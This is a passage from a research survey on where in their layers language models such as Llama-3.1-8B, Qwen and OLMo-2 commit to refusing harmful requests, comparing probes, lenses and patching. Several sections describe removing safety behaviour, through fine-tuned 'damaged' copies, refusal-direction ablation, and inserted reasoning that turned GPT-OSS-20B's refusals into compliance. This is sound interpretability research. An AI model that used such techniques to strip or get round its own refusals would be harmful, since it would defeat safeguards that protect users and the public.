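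This seems to conflict with the work on safety layers by Li, Yao and colleagues, who found that pretrained models lack the gap between harmful and ordinary requests. However, they compared whole states by cosine similarity, which mostly reflects the largest components, whereas a probe can pick out a small one. Both results would make sense if pretraining produces a weak harm signal and safety training strengthens it. That would also explain why Zhou, Yu and colleagues could separate malicious prompts from normal ones in models without safety training.

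A high probe score in the lowest layers may reflect the words in a request rather than a decision to refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier on the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence and privacy. Its average AUROC was 0.903 after the first layer and 0.937 at the best layer, 22 layers further up. A single attention step can collect telltale words from the request, so most of the early score probably reflects vocabulary. COAI Research's 13-layer gap in GPT-OSS-20B starts from a probe result at layer 7. Without a base model for comparison, we can't rule out that part of this gap exists only because models understand topics early.

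A probe's accuracy reveals little about whether a model has committed to refusing, because even a perfect score is compatible with a model that no longer refuses. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each intact model and applied it unchanged to the damaged copies, which had almost entirely stopped refusing. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 across six models, and it beat a baseline that used only the prompts' words in 67 of 72 cases. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts that neither the probe nor the damaging training had used, the probe scored 0.824 to 0.942 and the baseline scored 0.813, so the probe's lowest score was barely better than the baseline.

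### A lens dates particular words

Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, all of which open with "I'm sorry, but I". The model has 28 layers, which they number from zero. "Sorry" was not the top prediction in any of the refusals at layer 18, but it was in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23.

Howard and colleagues do not take this result, at about 0.8 of the model's depth, as support for the view that refusal is settled late. They write that it "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". One good reason to agree is that "sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the model has already written "I'm" when it predicts "sorry". Before the model wrote anything, a classifier applied to the last prompt token could already predict its refusals with an AUROC of 0.993.

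The depth also depends on which word is tracked. Howard and colleagues followed the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", in ten of these replies. In nine of them, it first became the top prediction somewhere between blocks 19 and 27, whereas "sorry" gives a sharp depth in the same refusals.

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens to follow the first word of the reply. They gave the models 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP dataset, each both with its four answer options and as an open question. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open questions most of the time, but hardly ever refused the same questions when it had to answer with a letter. They tracked the word "I", which is a good marker of refusal on these questions because it opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

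On open questions, the probability of the refusal word, "I", rose from layer 11 to layer 25. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal word stayed near zero. Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, showed the same contrast. The probability of the refusal word rose slowly from layer 16 to layer 35, while that of the correct letter jumped between layers 22 and 25.

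The jump shows that a tuned lens can register an abrupt change, so the slow rise of the refusal word is probably not just the lens blurring a sudden rise. It could still come from averaging across questions, if refusal forms suddenly in each question but at different layers. The team also trained a separate lens for each format, so the lens for open questions may show "I" at too early a layer.

The same study gives three different depths for the effect of the multiple-choice format. The cosine with the refusal direction shows an effect by layer 11, where that direction was strongest. At that layer, the states for open questions that Llama mostly refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12, but the same questions in multiple-choice form had a cosine below 0.04, about the same as harmless prompts. The lens shows the model settling on a letter between layers 15 and 18. The attention heads that contribute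 most to a letter answer are at layers 24 to 31.

Epifantsev and colleagues removed ten of those heads to test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. In Llama, this raised the probability of the refusal word from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The probability was about 50% when the prompt didn't demand a letter, so the late heads account for only a small part of the suppression. Removing them from Qwen3-8B did not bring the refusal word back at all. Most of the suppression must arise elsewhere, and the weak refusal direction at layer 11 suggests that it arises in earlier layers.

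### Patching an intact state into a damaged copy

Lee and colleagues run an intact model and a damaged copy side by side on the same text. At one layer, they overwrite the copy's whole state with the intact model's state, first for the prompt and then again for each token of the reply. The copy's own layers do the rest of the work. If $R(l)$ is the share of harmful requests that the copy refuses when the patch is at layer $l$, the transition depth is

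$$\ell^* = \min\{\, l : R(l) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R(L) \,\},$$

where $L$ is the last layer. A patch there simply hands over the intact model's finished state, so $R(L)$ is the highest rate one can expect.

In one set of Llama-3.1-8B copies, a patch at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, and a patch at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. The ceiling was 92% to 96%, so the transition depth is 15, the first tested layer where the patch restored at least half of the ceiling. A threshold of a quarter or three quarters gave the same layer. The team tested no layer between 12 and 15, so the true value could be 13 or 14.

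Overwriting so much of a model's state could cause refusals regardless of what the patch contains, so the study includes controls. Patching the copy with its own state changed nothing. When the patch came from the intact model's state on a harmless prompt, the copy refused at most 10% of requests at any layer. When it came from a different harmful prompt, the copy refused about half of requests with the patch at layer 18 or 23, and 90% to 95% at layer 27. So the patch restores refusal only if the state comes from a harmful request. In the middle layers, it works best when that request is the one the copy is answering. By layer 27 this hardly matters, perhaps because the state then contains little more than a generic refusal.

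Lee and colleagues measured the transition depth in six models from four families. They damaged the copies to different degrees. The table gives the results for the lightest damage that removed refusal and for the heaviest. The ± values are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Model | Total layers | Relative transition depth, lightest damage | Relative transition depth, heaviest damage | Layer, heaviest damage |
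| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.375 | 0.531 ± 0.108 | 17 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 0.406 | 0.469 ± 0.000 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.344 | 0.500 ± 0.054 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.375 | 0.525 ± 0.043 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.375 | 0.646 ± 0.000 | 31 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0.681 | 0.806 ± 0.048 | 39 |

The team patched only eight layers per model in these runs, spaced three to five layers apart, so a standard deviation of zero means that the result was the same one of those eight layers in every run. Some of the figures for the lightest damage also come from only one or two runs.

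In all six models, heavier damage moved the transition to a higher layer. In Qwen2.5-14B it went from 0.375 to 0.646 of the model's depth, or about 13 layers. The transition depth therefore depends on the damage as well as the model. An undamaged copy would refuse with a patch at any layer, so its transition depth would be the lowest layer tested. When the damage affects the upper layers, they may weaken or wrongly process a refusal signal that undamaged layers would have passed on, so that only a patch further up bypasses them. In Llama copies damaged only above layer 17, refusal returned only with a patch at layer 27 or 28.

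The match between patching and the interchange result in Llama-3.1-8B therefore deserves some caution. The transition was at layer 12 with the lightest damage and at layer 18 with an intermediate amount. But doubling the amount of damaging training at the upper end of the range left the average transition layer unchanged in every model, which suggests that something about the models limits how far the transition moves.

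Restored refusal shows that the intact state at a layer is sufficient for refusal, but not that the model has passed a point of no return there. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a chosen layer upward in four intact models, refusals disappeared whichever layer they started from, even when they changed only the final one. If a point of no return meant that no later change could stop a refusal, none would exist below the top of the model. The idea therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of change, such as a change to the information about harm.

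In the same four models, the last layer that writes to the refusal direction was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two. The two measures had a rank correlation of zero, so ordering the models by their last contribution to the refusal direction gives a different result from ordering them by patching.

A whole state also contains far more than one direction. At layer 18 of a damaged Llama copy, the full patch restored refusal for 90% of requests, while the single component that best summarized the difference between the intact and damaged states restored it for 35%. At layer 26, the full patch restored 95% and the single component 3%. In OLMo-2-13B, one component was enough to restore nearly all refusals. Models differ in how much of their refusal lies along one direction, so methods that move a single direction and methods that move the whole state may agree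 on depth in some models and not in others.

### The direction that classifies best may steer worst

Studies of knowledge-based refusal, in which a model declines because it doesn't know the answer, suggest that a model may not use a layer or direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones. Researchers often choose a layer or direction because of this separation and then assume that the model uses it.

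*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares six candidates for the refusal direction at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Some candidates, such as the weights of a probe or the difference between the average states for refusals and wrong answers, come from the data. The others relate more closely to the output. One is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a state into interpretable parts, and another is a direction optimized to make refusal openers more likely. The cosines between directions from the two groups are only 0.09 to 0.27.

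One of the probe directions separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other candidate, but adding it to the model's state had the weakest effect. The output-related directions had the strongest effect. The autoencoder feature turned all 30 wrong answers tested into replies that opened like refusals, with a push less than half the length of the state. The main probe direction needed a push about twice as long. Evidently, a direction can classify well because of features that don't produce the reply, such as a consistent difference in topic or tone.

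Even the effective directions mostly changed the opening of the reply. When the experimenter pushed wrong answers along the main probe direction by 0.9 times the length of the state, 97% of the replies opened like refusals, but only 30% became refusals. The rest opened with a phrase such as "As of" but then gave an answer. Writing the opening word for the model, without changing its internal state, produced refusals about as often. A researcher who measured only the first word would conclude that refusal is settled at the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figure reached 87%, but only with pushes much larger than the state. Smaller pushes gave 30% to 40%.

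Refusing for lack of knowledge might work differently from refusing to avoid harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something that doesn't exist, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something real but sensitive. The other two are similar requests that the model should answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds.

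The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the models, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. The part specific to knowledge-based refusal stood out only in the final layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

The two directions do overlap in early layers, and adding either one at the layer where they overlap most generally made the models refuse more. This shows that later layers respond to the added direction, but not that the model decides to refuse at that depth, because the team didn't test whether adding it at later layers has the same effect.

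The late part of the account depends on how depth was measured. Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific direction from the final layer and measured how far refused and answered prompts differ along it at each layer. This measure favors late layers, because hidden states tend to grow longer toward the top of a model and directions can change from layer to layer. Taking the direction from other layers gave a similar pattern, which addresses the problem of changing directions better than the problem of growing length.

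The classifier results, however, indicate that the model's states differed by the reason for refusing long before the final layers, where the difference became prominent. At the layer of greatest overlap in Llama-3-8B, a classifier trained on safety-based refusals sorted the knowledge prompts with 85% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge-based refusals sorted the safety prompts with only 59% accuracy. This asymmetry was present from the early layers on.

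The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow the same pattern. Methods that rely on any difference between states tend to give early depths, while those that compare a state with the final layer or with output words tend to give late ones. We would therefore expect a late result from a lens and an early one from a probe in almost any model, so finding both does little to support the two-stage view.

### An experiment that could separate the views

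Researchers could test whether refusal has a single depth by swapping harm information layer by layer. If they also applied probes and lenses to the same model, with the same matched requests and at the same tokens, they could see whether the three methods find different depths.

A swap can fail to prevent a refusal because the model has already decided to refuse, or because the harm direction at that layer no longer captures the information the model uses. The experimenters could distinguish these cases by training a separate probe on other prompts, a few layers above the swap. If that probe now classifies the request as harmless and the model still refuses, the model had probably already decided. If the probe still classifies the request as harmful, the swap didn't remove the information about harm, and the result doesn't show whether the model had decided by that layer.

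The experiment would also need many more prompts than earlier experiments. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson's 95% interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. Ruling out an effect of 0.02, a tenth of the one at layer 14, would take roughly twelve times as many pairs of requests as that study used.

For each request, the experimenters would then record the last layer at which the swap works and the first at which a refusal word is the top prediction. If the middle-layer view is right, the swap should stop working near the halfway point for most requests. If the two-stage view is right, it should keep working until 0.7 or 0.8 of the depth, well after probes have leveled off. If swaps in Llama-3.1-8B stopped working at layer 16 but refusal words became the top prediction around layer 24, the middle-layer view would be right about when the model commits to refusing,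 and the two-stage view about when it settles on the wording. The two views would then have disagreed about this model because they relied on different measurement methods.

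## Whether the depth stays the same as models grow

Llama-3.1-8B seems to commit to refusing by layer 16 of 32. A model with 80 layers might also commit by layer 16, or by layer 40, which is the same relative depth. Or only the order of events might carry over, and the larger model would still detect harm first and word the refusal last, but at layers that no simple rule predicts.

For a family of models with different numbers of layers $L$, the layer $l$ at which some event happens can be written as

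$$l = a + bL.$$

If the layer number is constant, $b$ is zero, and if the relative depth is constant, $a$ is zero and $b$ is that relative depth. Both can also be nonzero. For example, with $a = 8$ and $b = 0.25$, the event falls at layer 16 in a 32-layer model and at layer 28 in an 80-layer model.

Larger models usually have longer vectors as well as more layers, so a difference between two sizes may not come from the added layers. Parameter count is also a poor guide to layer count. For example, Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers.

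### What models do with extra layers

Research on how models use their depth supports a constant relative depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared a shallower and a deeper Qwen model that were trained separately. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the study fitted a linear map to predict the deeper model's state from the shallower model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the deeper model seems to do the same processing in smaller steps. If the extra layers had added new kinds of processing after the old ones, the best matches would have been between layers with the same number, such as layer 10 in both models.

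*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of those steps in Pythia models of several depths, as the angle by which each layer turns the residual vector. The first and last layers turned it by large angles in every model. The average angle in the layers between them fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's total number of layers. For example, if each middle layer of a 24-layer model turned the vector by 0.45 radians, each one in a 48-layer model would turn it by about 0.22.

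A few layers with fixed functions at either end of a model would barely change an otherwise constant relative depth. If the first and last layers had fixed functions and an event came 30% of the way through the rest, it would fall at layer 10 of 32 (a relative depth of 0.31) or layer 24 of 80 (0.30).

Liu and colleagues also found that the changes made by neighboring layers are only weakly correlated. They conclude that most middle layers do similar work and that the model gains accuracy by averaging out their errors. If models detect harm in this way, any single layer should matter less in a deeper model. Commitment to refusing would also spread over more layers, even if it stayed centered on the same relative depth.

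The midpoint of the network may matter. In Llama-3.1-70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the lower half of the layers changes the residual stream a lot, while the upper half mostly strengthens what is already there. Skipping upper layers while the model processed earlier tokens barely affected its processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. In the 8B version, erasing a token's state in an arithmetic problem affected the answer only when done before about the middle layer. If refusal works similarly, information about harm has to reach the template tokens by about the halfway point at both sizes. However, the experiments mainly used math problems, and most of the measurements used ten of them.

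The depth a model needs also depends on the task. Gupta and colleagues found that four models with up to 8 billion parameters, when answering multiple-choice questions, usually brought the valid options to the top of their predictions in the first half of the layers and chose among them in the second half. When the models recalled a fact several tokens long, the first token took more layers than the later ones. A larger model might recognize harm more easily and therefore at a lower relative depth, even if its layers otherwise correspond to those of a smaller model.

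### The layers chosen in the 2024 study

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models, including several sizes from each of five families. The table shows the layer from which they took each model's refusal direction.

| Family | Parameters | Chosen layer and total layers | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15/24, 17/32, 23/40, 62/80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
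| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 14/32, 26/40, 21/80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama-3 | 8B, 70B | 12/32, 25/80 | 0.38, 0.31 |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 20/32, 37/60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 10/18, 14/28 | 0.56, 0.50 |

In every family, the chosen layer's number is higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Relative depth has no common trend. From the smallest model to the largest, it falls in four families and rises in Qwen, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. In Llama-2, relative depth first rises by 0.21 and then falls by 0.39.

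Relative depth varies widely among the three models with at least 70 billion parameters, which are at 0.26, 0.31 and 0.78. The averages alone would fit a constant relative depth, since they are 0.52 for the smallest models in the five families and 0.49 for the largest.

Some of the chosen directions only narrowly passed the selection method's filters, so slightly different limits might have put other layers in the table, possibly distant ones. In Llama-3-70B, adding the direction to harmless requests produced a score equivalent to about a 53% chance of refusal, just above the required 50%. In Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, the chosen directions came within a tenth of the limit on side effects. The layer chosen in Qwen-72B was also just below the cut-off at 0.8 of the depth.

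The two Yi models match most closely in the table, but their directions came from different tokens of the prompt, the fifth-to-last in the 6B model and the last in the 34B model.

### Small replications on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

The best layer can also vary between studies of the same model. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal replication by one person, computed a refusal direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured compliance with harmful requests after removing it. Average compliance was 80% with the direction from layer 9, 34% with the one from layer 10 and 57% with the one from layer 11. The July 2026 replication on the same model found layer 12 strongest. The two results differ by 0.09 in relative depth, more than the 0.06 difference between the layers that Arditi and colleagues chose in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B.

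The same replication found no dominant direction in the two smallest Llama models. Removing a single direction raised compliance to at most 21% in Llama-3.2-1B and 15% in Llama-3.2-3B, so these models have no clear best layer to compare with the 8B model's. Small size alone can't explain this, because the same method raised compliance to 96% in Qwen3-1.7B. The contrast with the 8B model could also come from training, since that model belongs to a different release, Llama-3.1. These results are only suggestive because they come from one experimenter and a handful of models.

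### OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues provide a better comparison by measuring the transition depth in two OLMo-2 models from the same release, one with 32 layers and one with 40. The models' relative transition depths differ by only about 0.03 at each of the three damage levels with results for both. Under heavy damage, both transitions are near the halfway point.

This fits a constant relative depth, but it doesn't rule out a constant layer number. In another set of damaged 13B copies, the transition was at layer 19 in all three. Because the team patched only every few layers, the true transition could be anywhere from about layer 16 to layer 19. The three heavily damaged 7B copies had transitions at layers 15, 15 and 18, so both models could have a transition around layer 16. The two models have too similar a number of layers for a sharper test. If the 7B model's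 transition is at layer 16, a constant relative depth puts the 13B model's at layer 20, only four layers later.

The harm probe results are also inconclusive. A probe scored an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 9 of the 7B model and 0.961 at layer 12 of the 13B model, about the same relative depth. Interpolating between the 7B model's tested layers gives 0.960 at its layer 12, so the 13B model's score fits a constant layer number slightly better than a constant relative depth. In later layers, the scores change so little in both models that almost any two layers would match.

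The two 48-layer models in the same study, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B, had later transitions, but they come from different families than the models with fewer layers, so the number of layers may not be the reason.

### Single attention heads in larger models

Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four generations, using two tests of individual attention heads. One is the interchange test. The other weakens the signal for a sensitive topic in a single head's output and measures how much more likely this makes the answer to a matched control question, in nats per token (a logarithmic unit).

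| Models compared | Strongest effect of weakening one head | Relative depth of that head | Relative depth of the interchange candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 0.50 and 0.57 | 0.50 and 0.90 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) and Phi-4 (14B) | 1.422 and 0.083 | 0.41 and 0.60 | 0.41 and 0.95 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 0.61 and 0.88 | 0.47 and 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 0.64 and 0.96 | 0.89 and 0.99 |

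(The depths for the Phi models are recalculated from the layer numbers.)

In all four pairs, the strongest head has less effect in the larger model. Weakening it makes each token of the control answer about 2.5 times as likely in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1.6% more likely in Qwen2.5-72B. This is consistent with the averaging account, which suggests that larger models spread similar work over more components. But the raw effects are not fully comparable, because the models also differ in how strongly they react to the sensitive question. On the interchange test, which corrects for this, the selected head matters less in three of the larger models but more in Qwen3-32B, where it accounts for 3.2% of the gap, compared with 1.1% in the 8B model.

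The selected heads are also at a greater relative depth in every larger model. Taken at face value, this means the step from detecting a sensitive topic to refusing happens proportionally later as models grow, which would contradict the idea that its relative depth stays constant.

But the heads may not have the same function at both sizes. Frank's gate is a head that later heads depend on, so the interchange candidate in Qwen2.5-72B can't be one, because it is in the last layer. When a signal is spread over many heads, a head near the output may rank first simply because no single earlier head has much effect. Frank did not test whether later heads depend on the candidates in the larger models, and doesn't claim that these candidates are equivalent to the gates in the smaller models.

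The selection is also unstable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the interchange candidate moved from layer 13 to the last of the model's 28 layers when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. The two tests also disagree by 14 layers in both Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4. The finding that single heads have less effect as models grow therefore seems more reliable than the apparent move toward the output.

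### A layer-by-layer reading of a 64-layer model

*Question, Then Affirm* covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-VL-27B. The prompts present the same harmful claim as a statement, a question, or a question followed by "Yes". The model refused 30% of the statements, 8% of the questions and 19% of the questions followed by "Yes", although the last form endorses the claim as much as the statement does.

A simple classifier could tell the three forms apart at layer 1. At each layer, the researchers also calculated the direction between the average states of refused and answered prompts, and tested how well it separated other prompts that the model refused from those it answered. The AUROC first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31, or 0.48 of the depth, and reached at least 0.996 between layers 50 and 55.

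The study's patching sweep copied states from a refused statement into the run for the matching question with "Yes". In the main set of 13 cases, this moved the scores for the first word of the reply a median of 13% of the way toward the refused run at layer 33, 40% at layer 37 and 60% at layer 48.

This is some of the better evidence against a constant layer number. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 15 restored most refusals, while in this model patching had almost no effect even at layer 24. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues replaced the states of every token in the prompt and reply. When only two tokens are replaced, later layers can still get the original information from the other tokens.

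Earlier tokens apparently still affect whether this model refuses at 0.8 of its depth, at least through what the model reads from them while writing its reply. In seven other cases, replacing only the last token's state at layers 51 to 54 removed refusal in four, while replacing the states of all tokens from the final punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven. This limits how far the results on math problems, where upper layers passed little information between tokens, apply to refusal.

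The sweep reaches its halfway value between layers 45 and 48, or 0.70 to 0.75 of the depth, which is well above the OLMo-2 results. The difference in method could be enough to produce this gap without any effect of size. The study doesn't include a smaller version of the model, so it can't show whether the depth changes as models grow.

The order of events has been more consistent across models than the depth at which they occur. In this 64-layer model, refusal is readable around the midpoint, well before a patch can largely determine the first word. The different roles that Weng and colleagues found for attention and MLPs also held across all the model sizes they tested.

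### From open models to closed ones

All of these measurements require access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models can stand in for closed ones. They asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model, yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model favored one answer. They also removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each removal changed that preference.

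For the median pair of an open and a closed model, one model's preferences accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's ($r^2$ = 0.67). The effects of removing sentences were less similar, with an $r^2$ of 0.40. Models that agree on an answer can therefore rely on different parts of the prompt. Pairs of open models had almost the same values, 0.65 and 0.40, so the closed models were not unusual in this respect.

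Similar internal measurements don't guarantee similar causes either. Attention patterns agreed closely between open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered. By analogy, if a developer found that harm becomes readable at the same relative depth in a closed model as in Llama, that would not show that the two models commit to refusing at the same depth.

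Chlenski and colleagues studied classification, not refusal, and did not compare depths. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because those models' interfaces don't return the necessary probabilities. The largest model in Frank's comparison has 72 billion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues studied open models with up to a trillion parameters, but their findings are about how widely refusal is spread across layers and don't settle whether its depth changes with size.

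A refusal from a closed product may not come from the model's layers. In the commercial image generators that *Question, Then Affirm* covers, a request can fail because of a filter on the prompt, a check on the output or the model itself, and outsiders can't tell which. For a closed chat model that does refuse by itself, a reasonable first guess is that the decision occurs about halfway through the layers, though given the spread among open models, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 of the depth wouldn't be surprising.

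### A size sweep that could settle the question

The Pythia models would be a good starting point, because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. The 1B and 1.4B versions have vectors of the same length but 16 and 24 layers respectively, so comparing them isolates the effect of extra layers. Comparing the 1.4B version with the 410M version, which also has 24 layers but vectors half as long, isolates the effect of width. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters, has 36 layers.

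None of these models has been trained to refuse, so the experimenters would have to give them all the same refusal training. They would need several training runs per size, since the transition differed by three layers even among damaged copies of the same OLMo-2 model. They could then swap harm information layer by layer, using the same matched requests for all sizes. Unlike measuring the transition depth, this doesn't require damaged copies.

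If the 16-layer model commits at layer 8, a constant layer number predicts layer 8 in the 36-layer model too, while a constant relative depth predicts layer 18. These predictions are far enough apart to distinguish even with an error of two layers in each measurement. The smallest models might refuse based on keywords instead of meaning, so the sweep would be worth repeating on a more recent family with 30 to 80 layers. If the results at both scales lay close to one line, its intercept $a$ and slope $b$ would show whether the layer number or the relative depth stays constant. If repeated runs at each size agreed but the results for different sizes did not lie close to one line, the number of layers would not be enough to predict where a model commits.

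## Whether the depth stays the same across model families and architectures

Models of the same size differ in their training data, safety training and design details. The depth of refusal should vary little between them if it follows from how transformers work in general. But if it depends on these differences, a result from Llama is weak evidence about Qwen, and even weaker evidence about models without attention.

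### Four open models tested near the halfway point

Reblitz-Richardson compared four models and found that Llama-3.1-8B's commitment came before layer 16 in the swap experiment, but found no such early commitment in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B.

The main test for Llama, OLMo and Qwen was the same swap of harm information between matched requests, made at each model's middle layer. At layer 16 of Llama, removing harmful content moved the refusal measure in the expected direction for only 51% of 36 pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

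| Model | Total layers | Layer tested | Effect of removing harmful content | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | −0.014 (not distinguishable from zero) | Between layers 14 and 16 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 16 | −0.62 | Layer 16 or later |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 | −2.70 | Layer 14 or later |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | No swap | No swap | Can change during the written reasoning |

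The effect sizes are not comparable between rows. The Qwen figure uses rescaled activations, and even for layer 12 of Llama, the effect in the study is −0.11 in one test and −0.57 in another.

Only Llama was tested at several layers (8, 12, 14 and 16), so only Llama has an upper limit on the layer where it commits. OLMo and Qwen have only lower limits. OLMo could commit at layer 17 or at layer 30, and Qwen still responded at layer 14 both when harmful content was removed and when it was added. The comparison is therefore evidence that Llama commits earlier than OLMo, but it can't be used to estimate how much earlier.

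The samples are also small, with Qwen's result coming from 19 pairs. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded set, so its result depends on an internal measure rather than on its replies.

The models fall in the same order on another measurement from the same study. Removing a refusal direction worked best at 0.41 of the depth in Llama, 0.50 in Qwen and 0.59 in OLMo. The best layer for an intervention need not be where a model commits to refusing, but it is mildly reassuring that Llama's layer is the earliest on both measures.

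### How a matched depth shrank a difference

Reblitz-Richardson also compared how strongly each model responded to added and removed harm, using an asymmetry score:

$$A = \frac{|\text{effect of adding}| - |\text{effect of removing}|}{|\text{effect of adding}| + |\text{effect of removing}|}.$$

The score is +1 if only adding harmful content matters and −1 if only removing it does. At layer 16 in Llama, adding harmful content had an effect of 0.142 and removing it had an effect of 0.014, which gives a score of +0.82. OLMo's score at the same layer was 1.03 lower, or about −0.21. These results suggest that Llama is a different kind of model from OLMo, in which adding harmful content can cause a refusal but removing it can't prevent one.

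At layer 12, where removing harm still affected both models, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54. The difference shrank to 0.26, and the 95% intervals overlap (−0.47 to +0.03 for Llama, −0.81 to −0.32 for OLMo). Most of the original difference came from layer 16 being after commitment in Llama but not in OLMo. If the remaining 0.26 is real, confirming it reliably would take roughly four times as many pairs.

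Comparing model families at a fixed layer is a problem because two models with the same number of layers can be at different stages of the computation at layer 16.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests, as a hypothesis for further tests, that models with a narrower basis for refusal might stay open to change for longer, which could explain the different timing. Refusal in OLMo depends mainly on a single harm signal, while in Llama it draws on a broader set of moral content, identified by comparing the models' internal states on moral and neutral texts. But the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and developer, any of which could explain the timing, and Qwen's basis for refusal was too uncertain to help test the idea.

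GPT-OSS-20B can't be placed on the same depth scale, because the only good evidence that its decision is reversible comes from its replies, which don't identify a layer. Its decision changed when Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued for or against refusing. The harder test, changing refusal to compliance, succeeded on six of ten requests at first and five of ten when repeated. The model's state at the end of the inserted reasoning also moved along the refusal direction, but it moved at least as far along about one in five random directions.

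### Family patterns that depend on the method

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, reported a clear difference between families. They compared six small chat models by looking for the layer where harmful and harmless prompts form the most distinct groups. They first reduced the activations to a few dimensions with either PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, or UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep similar points close together.

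| Model | Best layer with PCA | Relative depth | Best layer with UMAP | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1 of 24 | 0.04 | 5 of 24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 4 of 28 | 0.14 | 18 of 28 | 0.64 |
| Bloom-560M | 5 of 24 | 0.21 | 22 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Bloom-3B | 6 of 30 | 0.20 | 25 of 30 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 of 28 | 0.86 | 15 of 28 | 0.54 |

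With PCA, the best layer differs clearly by family, coming earliest in Qwen2 and latest in Llama. With UMAP, Bloom's best layer moves from the lower quarter of the model to the top, and the larger Qwen2 model's best layer comes later than the larger Llama's. Switching between PCA and UMAP changes the best layer about as much as switching families does.

The prompts are also a problem, because Hildebrandt and colleagues took the harmless ones from Alpaca and the harmful ones from research on attacks, and vocabulary alone can separate these two sets almost perfectly. The best layer of 1 in Qwen2-0.5B probably reflects the prompts' wording rather than refusal. None of these layers shows where a model commits to refusing, since the study didn't change the models' internal states.

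*HARC* finds more agreement across model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, and the paper reports the same general structure in five families. The paper's scoring rule favors layers where the two directions are clearly distinct. It picked layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, roughly 75% to 88% of the way through both models.

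This match is weaker evidence for a constant relative depth than it looks, because the rule excludes the last few layers. The highest layer it allows is 28 in Llama and 24 in Qwen, and in both models it selected the four highest layers allowed. Without the limit, it might have selected higher layers, and not necessarily at the same relative depth.

The broadest evidence for a shared order still comes from Weng and colleagues. In all 18 chat models they studied, harm information entered mainly through early attention, and refusal words formed mainly in later MLPs. But when they measured six of these models and their base versions on identical inputs, the exact distribution over layers varied from model to model.

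### Mixture-of-experts models

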